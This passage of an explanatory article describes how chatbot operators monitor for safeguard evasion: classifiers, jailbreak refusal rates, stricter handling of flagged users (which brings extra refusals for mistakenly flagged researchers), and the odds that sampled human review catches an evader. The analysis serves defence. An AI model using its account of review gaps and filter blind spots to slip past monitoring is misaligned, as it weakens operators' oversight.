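Chatbot developers describe monitoring of this kind but publish little about how well it works. Anthropic lists access controls, safety training and offline monitoring alongside Fable 5's classifiers. OpenAI reports that it made its safeguards for Astra better at using context from several conversations, and that it also uses activation classifiers and offline detection. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but these figures measure the chatbots' own refusals, not the monitoring.

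OpenAI also makes Astra more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high risk. This spares most people the extra refusals that a wide safety margin causes. But a security researcher whom OpenAI has flagged by mistake will get more refusals than a colleague who asks the same questions.

#### Delayed and sampled review

People can check some of the content that the filter has allowed. If they review a random share $s$ of allowed messages and recognise every violation, the chance that they catch at least one of an evader's $n$ successful messages is

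$$1 - (1-s)^n.$$

With $s = 1\%$, someone who gets a single message through will almost certainly escape. Someone who gets 118 through, the number at which a copy began to save queries in the earlier example, has a 69% chance of being caught. Sampled review therefore works best against the people who gain most from a copy.

The sample of messages that reviewers check has to be at least partly random. Reviewers often concentrate on messages that the filter scored close to its threshold, but an evader may have found content that the filter scores as clearly safe. Random review takes a lot of work. At 30 seconds a message, checking 1% of a million daily messages takes 83 hours of work a day.

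Delay matters less for a social platform than for a chatbot, because the platform can remove a post and everything linked to it, while a chatbot can't take back instructions the user has already read. In both cases, the operator can use each miss that reviewers find in the next round of training, then run the retrained filter over stored messages to look for similar misses.

To connect an evader's attempts over time, a service has to keep users' messages. According to thezvi, people who wanted to use Fable 5 had to accept that Anthropic would retain their data for 30 days. A longer period lets a service connect attempts spread over several weeks, but it also exposes more private messages if someone breaks into the service.
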